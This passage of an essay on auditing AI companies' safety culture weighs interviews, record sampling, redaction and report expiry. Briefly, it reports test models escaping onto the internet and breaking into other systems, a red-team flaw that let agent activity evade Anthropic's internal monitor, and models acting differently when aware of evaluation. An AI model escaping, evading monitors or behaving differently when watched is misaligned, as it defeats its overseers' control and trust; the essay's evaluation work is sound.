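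Clear written rules about what employees may tell an evaluator would help move a company from one row to another, as would employees seeing that colleagues who spoke to the last evaluator still have their jobs. Private conversations would also help. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to allow "candid and direct one-on-one communication with relevant staff". An employee who needs approval first, or who talks with a manager in the room, is likely to behave like someone in the first row.

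Informal contact may produce more candor than any formal interview. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that employees may casually tell on-site evaluators things they would not report through documented channels, including worries they have kept from their managers. Evaluators could detect more problems over lunch in the canteen than through another ten scheduled interviews. The paper, most of whose authors work at the research organization GovAI, lists these informal disclosures among the risks that might deter companies, and a company's lawyers have good reason to object to them.

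An evaluator can also estimate candor by finding an incident in the company's records that all 15 interviewees must know about, asking each of them what has gone wrong lately, and counting how many mention it. If three do, the estimated disclosure rate is 20%, although with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 48%. The estimate is probably too high, because people talk more freely about an incident that is already on file than about one that isn't. But if nobody mentions the incident, the evaluator should not put much trust in interviews that reveal no problems.

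### Put specific problems ahead of good impressions

A sensible first rule is to give a specific adverse finding more weight than a favorable impression. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a company is dysfunctional, and that evaluators find the staff thoughtful and committed at 90% of sound companies and 80% of dysfunctional ones. A good impression would then lower the chance of dysfunction only to about 28%. These rates are plausible, since almost everyone whom Dixon-Woods and colleagues met in English health care was committed to safe care.

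An employee might say that someone switched off a monitoring system for two weeks in May to meet a deadline. If evaluators would hear something this specific at 20% of dysfunctional companies and 2% of sound ones, hearing it raises the probability that the company is dysfunctional from 30% to about 81%, even before they check it. If they would hear a vague complaint that managers care only about speed at 60% of dysfunctional companies and 50% of sound ones, that complaint raises the probability only to about 34%.

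The earlier cases mostly support this rule. At Davis-Besse, visiting inspectors praised employees' freedom to raise concerns while summaries of reports about the acid were in front of them. At Burton, the specific allegation about death certificates was apparently mistaken, but inspectors could settle it by checking the records. Texas City fits less well because the consultants' main finding there was a general fear of catastrophe, which the rule would undervalue. That finding was convincing because many people shared the fear, so an evaluator should treat a complaint from most of the workforce as seriously as a specific one from a single employee.

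The rule could also penalize companies for being open. At a company with a good culture, employees may readily describe a recent mistake and what they did about it. An evaluator should count a problem against the company mainly if managers did not know about it, or knew and did nothing.

### Use interviews to choose which records to check

Interviews are more useful for finding evidence than for replacing it. Suppose a company has 1,000 records of decisions to release a model or expand its use, and in five of them someone overrode a safety objection without giving a reason. An evaluator with time to read 50 records, chosen at random, has about a 23% chance of seeing at least one of the five. If an employee mentions that one team has been under pressure, and that team's 100 records include all five, reading 50 of those at random raises the chance to about 97%.

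The employee in this example does not have to accuse anyone or know about the overrides. People may be more willing to say which team is overworked than to report a colleague. The evaluator also does not have to judge whether the employee is telling the truth, which people can do only slightly better than chance.

Charnock and colleagues describe how METR and Redwood Research, while investigating the break-in at Hugging Face, asked how OpenAI had put together the data it gave them and then requested a more complete set of transcripts. Evaluators on site can also compare what a company tells them with what they observe, which makes omissions easier to spot.

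A record that confirms an employee's account is also easier to publish than the account itself. Under Apollo's terms at OpenAI, for example, a lead can be made public once a log entry confirms it, even if the conversation it came from cannot.

An evaluator who follows only leads from interviews will miss a hazard that the whole staff regards as normal. The evaluator should therefore spend part of the reading time, perhaps a third, on records chosen at random or because they depart from the company's written rules. Some decisions leave no record. If nobody can produce the paperwork for an important release, the evaluator should report that as a finding.

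### Ask who chose the interviewees and who could edit the report

A favorable report should carry less weight the more control the company had over it. In the earlier example, letting managers pick the 15 interviewees cut the chance of detection from 37% to about 9%. That is no higher than the assumed false alarm rate, so a clean visit would leave the probability at its initial 30%.

Company control over publication similarly weakens a clean report. Suppose the interviewees were properly chosen and the evaluator detects 37% of problems, but the company uses its redaction right to remove half of all alarms from the published text. A clean report then leaves the probability of a problem at 27% instead of 23%. If the company could remove every alarm without anyone noticing, a clean report would provide no evidence of safety. Readers are better off when evaluators may say that a redaction affected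 their conclusions, as Apollo, METR and Transluce can.

Charnock and colleagues mention that a contract could let a company withdraw before the evaluators publish. Readers who know about the assessment could still learn something from the missing report. If companies withdraw only after an alarm, and sound and dysfunctional ones are equally likely to do so, a missing report raises the probability that the company is dysfunctional to 61%, just as the alarm itself would. Readers who never heard about the assessment learn nothing, so evaluators should announce their work before it begins, as Apollo and Transluce did at OpenAI.

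A company's control over a visit is a reason to discount only the favorable findings. The panel at Boeing found that employees distrusted the reporting system even though the company had arranged the interviews. A criticism that emerges despite that much control is more convincing than one from a visit where the evaluators could go wherever they liked.

Companies sometimes have good reasons to refuse a request. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies give evaluators any relevant information they ask for unless there is a specific reason to refuse, and that they explain that reason to the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues go further and say that auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as auditing standards in other fields already provide. Together, these recommendations suggest treating a justified refusal as missing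 evidence, which counts neither for nor against the company, and an unexplained refusal as a bad sign.

### Set an expiry date

Even an accurate finding goes out of date as staff, managers and models change. Suppose a clean visit to a company with frank employees lowers the probability of a serious problem from 30% to 16%, and half of that reduction disappears every six months. The probability will be back to 23% after six months and about 26% after a year.

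How long an assessment remains reassuring depends on its subject. Brundage and colleagues would reassess safety culture and governance, which change slowly, once or twice a year, but review training runs, releases and incidents as they happen and monitor models' behavior continuously. They also want each conclusion to come with the conditions it depends on, and to lapse automatically if any of those conditions no longer holds. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

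Assessing culture once a year is probably too infrequent for an AI company. OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact about a month after METR published its report on the Hugging Face break-in. By October, nobody should have relied on anything METR's investigators had learned that summer about how freely people talked. A conclusion about culture should therefore expire after about six months, or sooner if the company dismisses people who dealt with evaluators, changes its rules on speaking to outsiders, replaces its safety leadership or hands an important safety task to AI agents.

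Continuous assessment avoids stale conclusions but gives evaluators time to get used to what they see, as the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse did. A compromise would be to keep one team in the company and have different people repeat the interviews every six months.

Adverse findings should not expire in the same way, because a company could then wait for a criticism to lapse without fixing anything. A serious finding should stand until someone from outside the company has checked the fix.

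### How AI companies differ from plants

Evaluators of AI companies have few past accidents to learn from. Researchers can compare hospitals' accreditation scores with thousands of deaths a year, but the index covers only nine AI companies, and most of the disasters people fear have not happened. That is too little data to calculate how well a rating predicts disasters.

Less serious incidents can partly fill the gap. Charnock and colleagues list cases from 2026 at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which a model being tested got onto the internet and broke into another organization's systems. Because similar failures occurred at all three companies, an evaluator can compare their safety cultures using facts that can be checked: how long each company took to notice, who told the victims, and whether the fix covered other tests with the same weakness.

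AI agents also do much of the work at these companies, so staff interviews cover less of what happens than they would at a refinery. An engineer may supervise dozens of agents without reviewing most of what they do. But agents leave transcripts of their work, which people seldom do. An evaluator with access to these transcripts can examine ordinary working days from months before anyone announced a visit.

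For some questions, technical tests deserve more weight than interviews. In March 2026, a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues recount that METR found a setting that, when changed, caused the system to misclassify an agent's activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Three weeks was long enough because the visitor had a specific system to attack and the skill to do it. Fifteen conversations about safety culture would almost certainly not have revealed the flaw, since the employees did not know about it.

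But transcripts have limits. METR and Redwood Research had far more transcripts than they could read in their six days on site at OpenAI, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also could not question the model involved. Apollo Research and OpenAI have shown that a model's awareness of being evaluated affects its behavior, so transcripts of everyday internal use are better evidence than a test staged for the evaluator.

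People still decide which permissions an agent gets, who reads the warnings about it and whether a deadline justifies ignoring them. An evaluator could ask these people what they did about the last 20 warnings, then check their answers against the logs.

### Objections to the rules

The 16% figure is misleading on its own because it rests on guesses. Nobody knows what share of AI companies have a serious hidden problem, or how many employees would reveal it. With the middle row's detection rate of 37%, a clean visit would lower a prior of 10% to about 7% and a prior of 50% to about 41%, so the final figure depends more on the prior than on the visit.

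The likelihood ratio does not depend on the prior. In both cases the clean result is 0.7 times as likely at a dysfunctional company as at a sound one, which is weak evidence. Evaluators could therefore report their estimated detection and false alarm rates, each as a range, and let readers supply their own priors. They should write down these estimates before the visit, or they will be tempted to adjust them to fit the conclusion. An evaluator who prefers words to numbers can instead write "we would probably have missed a problem known only to a few people".

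Companies can also game soft evidence by coaching their staff. If evaluators always ask how the boss takes bad news, everyone will soon have a good story ready. Companies can game hard evidence too, as the pollution figures in Gujarat showed, but falsifying a log takes more than rehearsing an answer. Varying the questions would make coaching harder. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators have secrets worth protecting too, such as test questions that a developer has not seen. Interview questions and the list of people the evaluator plans to see next are also worth protecting.

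Companies have strong reasons to keep parts of an assessment secret. Evaluators may see information that competitors or attackers could use, and a voluntary assessment can expose a company to lawsuits that a less cooperative competitor avoids. Charnock and colleagues cite a court order that forced the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. If every redaction counted against a company, fewer companies would let evaluators in.

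A company can protect its secrets without losing the evaluators' findings. Evaluators can read sensitive material on the company's own computers and give its board an unredacted report. AI Evaluator Forum proposes limiting redactions to a few purposes, such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and requiring the company to make them within a fixed time. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator temporarily barred from joining a competitor could pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to join one immediately. But when a company withholds something, even for an excellent reason, outsiders learn nothing more, so they can accept the reason without being reassured.

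The last objection is that rules like these discard information that only insiders can provide. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body representing leading AI developers, notes that internal teams know their systems deeply and argues that outside assessments should complement their work, not replace it. A researcher's unease about a training run may be the first sign of trouble, months before anything appears in a log. An experienced evaluator may also sense, without being able to prove it, that people are holding back.

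Under these rules, evaluators can let an impression guide where they look next, which is often its most valuable use, but they can't clear a company on an impression alone. They can also report impressions if they label them as such and say how many people they come from. "Nine of the 15 people we interviewed expected to suffer for raising a concern" is far more useful than "we sensed some anxiety". AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to let evaluators explain where they disagree with each other and with employees, which would give readers some idea of how much an impression depends on who formed it.

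Evaluators could also test how accurate their impressions are. At the end of the first week, each team member could privately write down the probability that the company has a serious undisclosed problem in, say, its monitoring, security or treatment of staff who object. They could then compare these forecasts with what the team had established by the end of the visit and with whatever came to light over the next two years. It would take many visits to learn much, and some problems would never surface. But recording the forecasts would take almost no effort, and if an evaluator's early hunches usually turned out right, the next one would deserve more weight.
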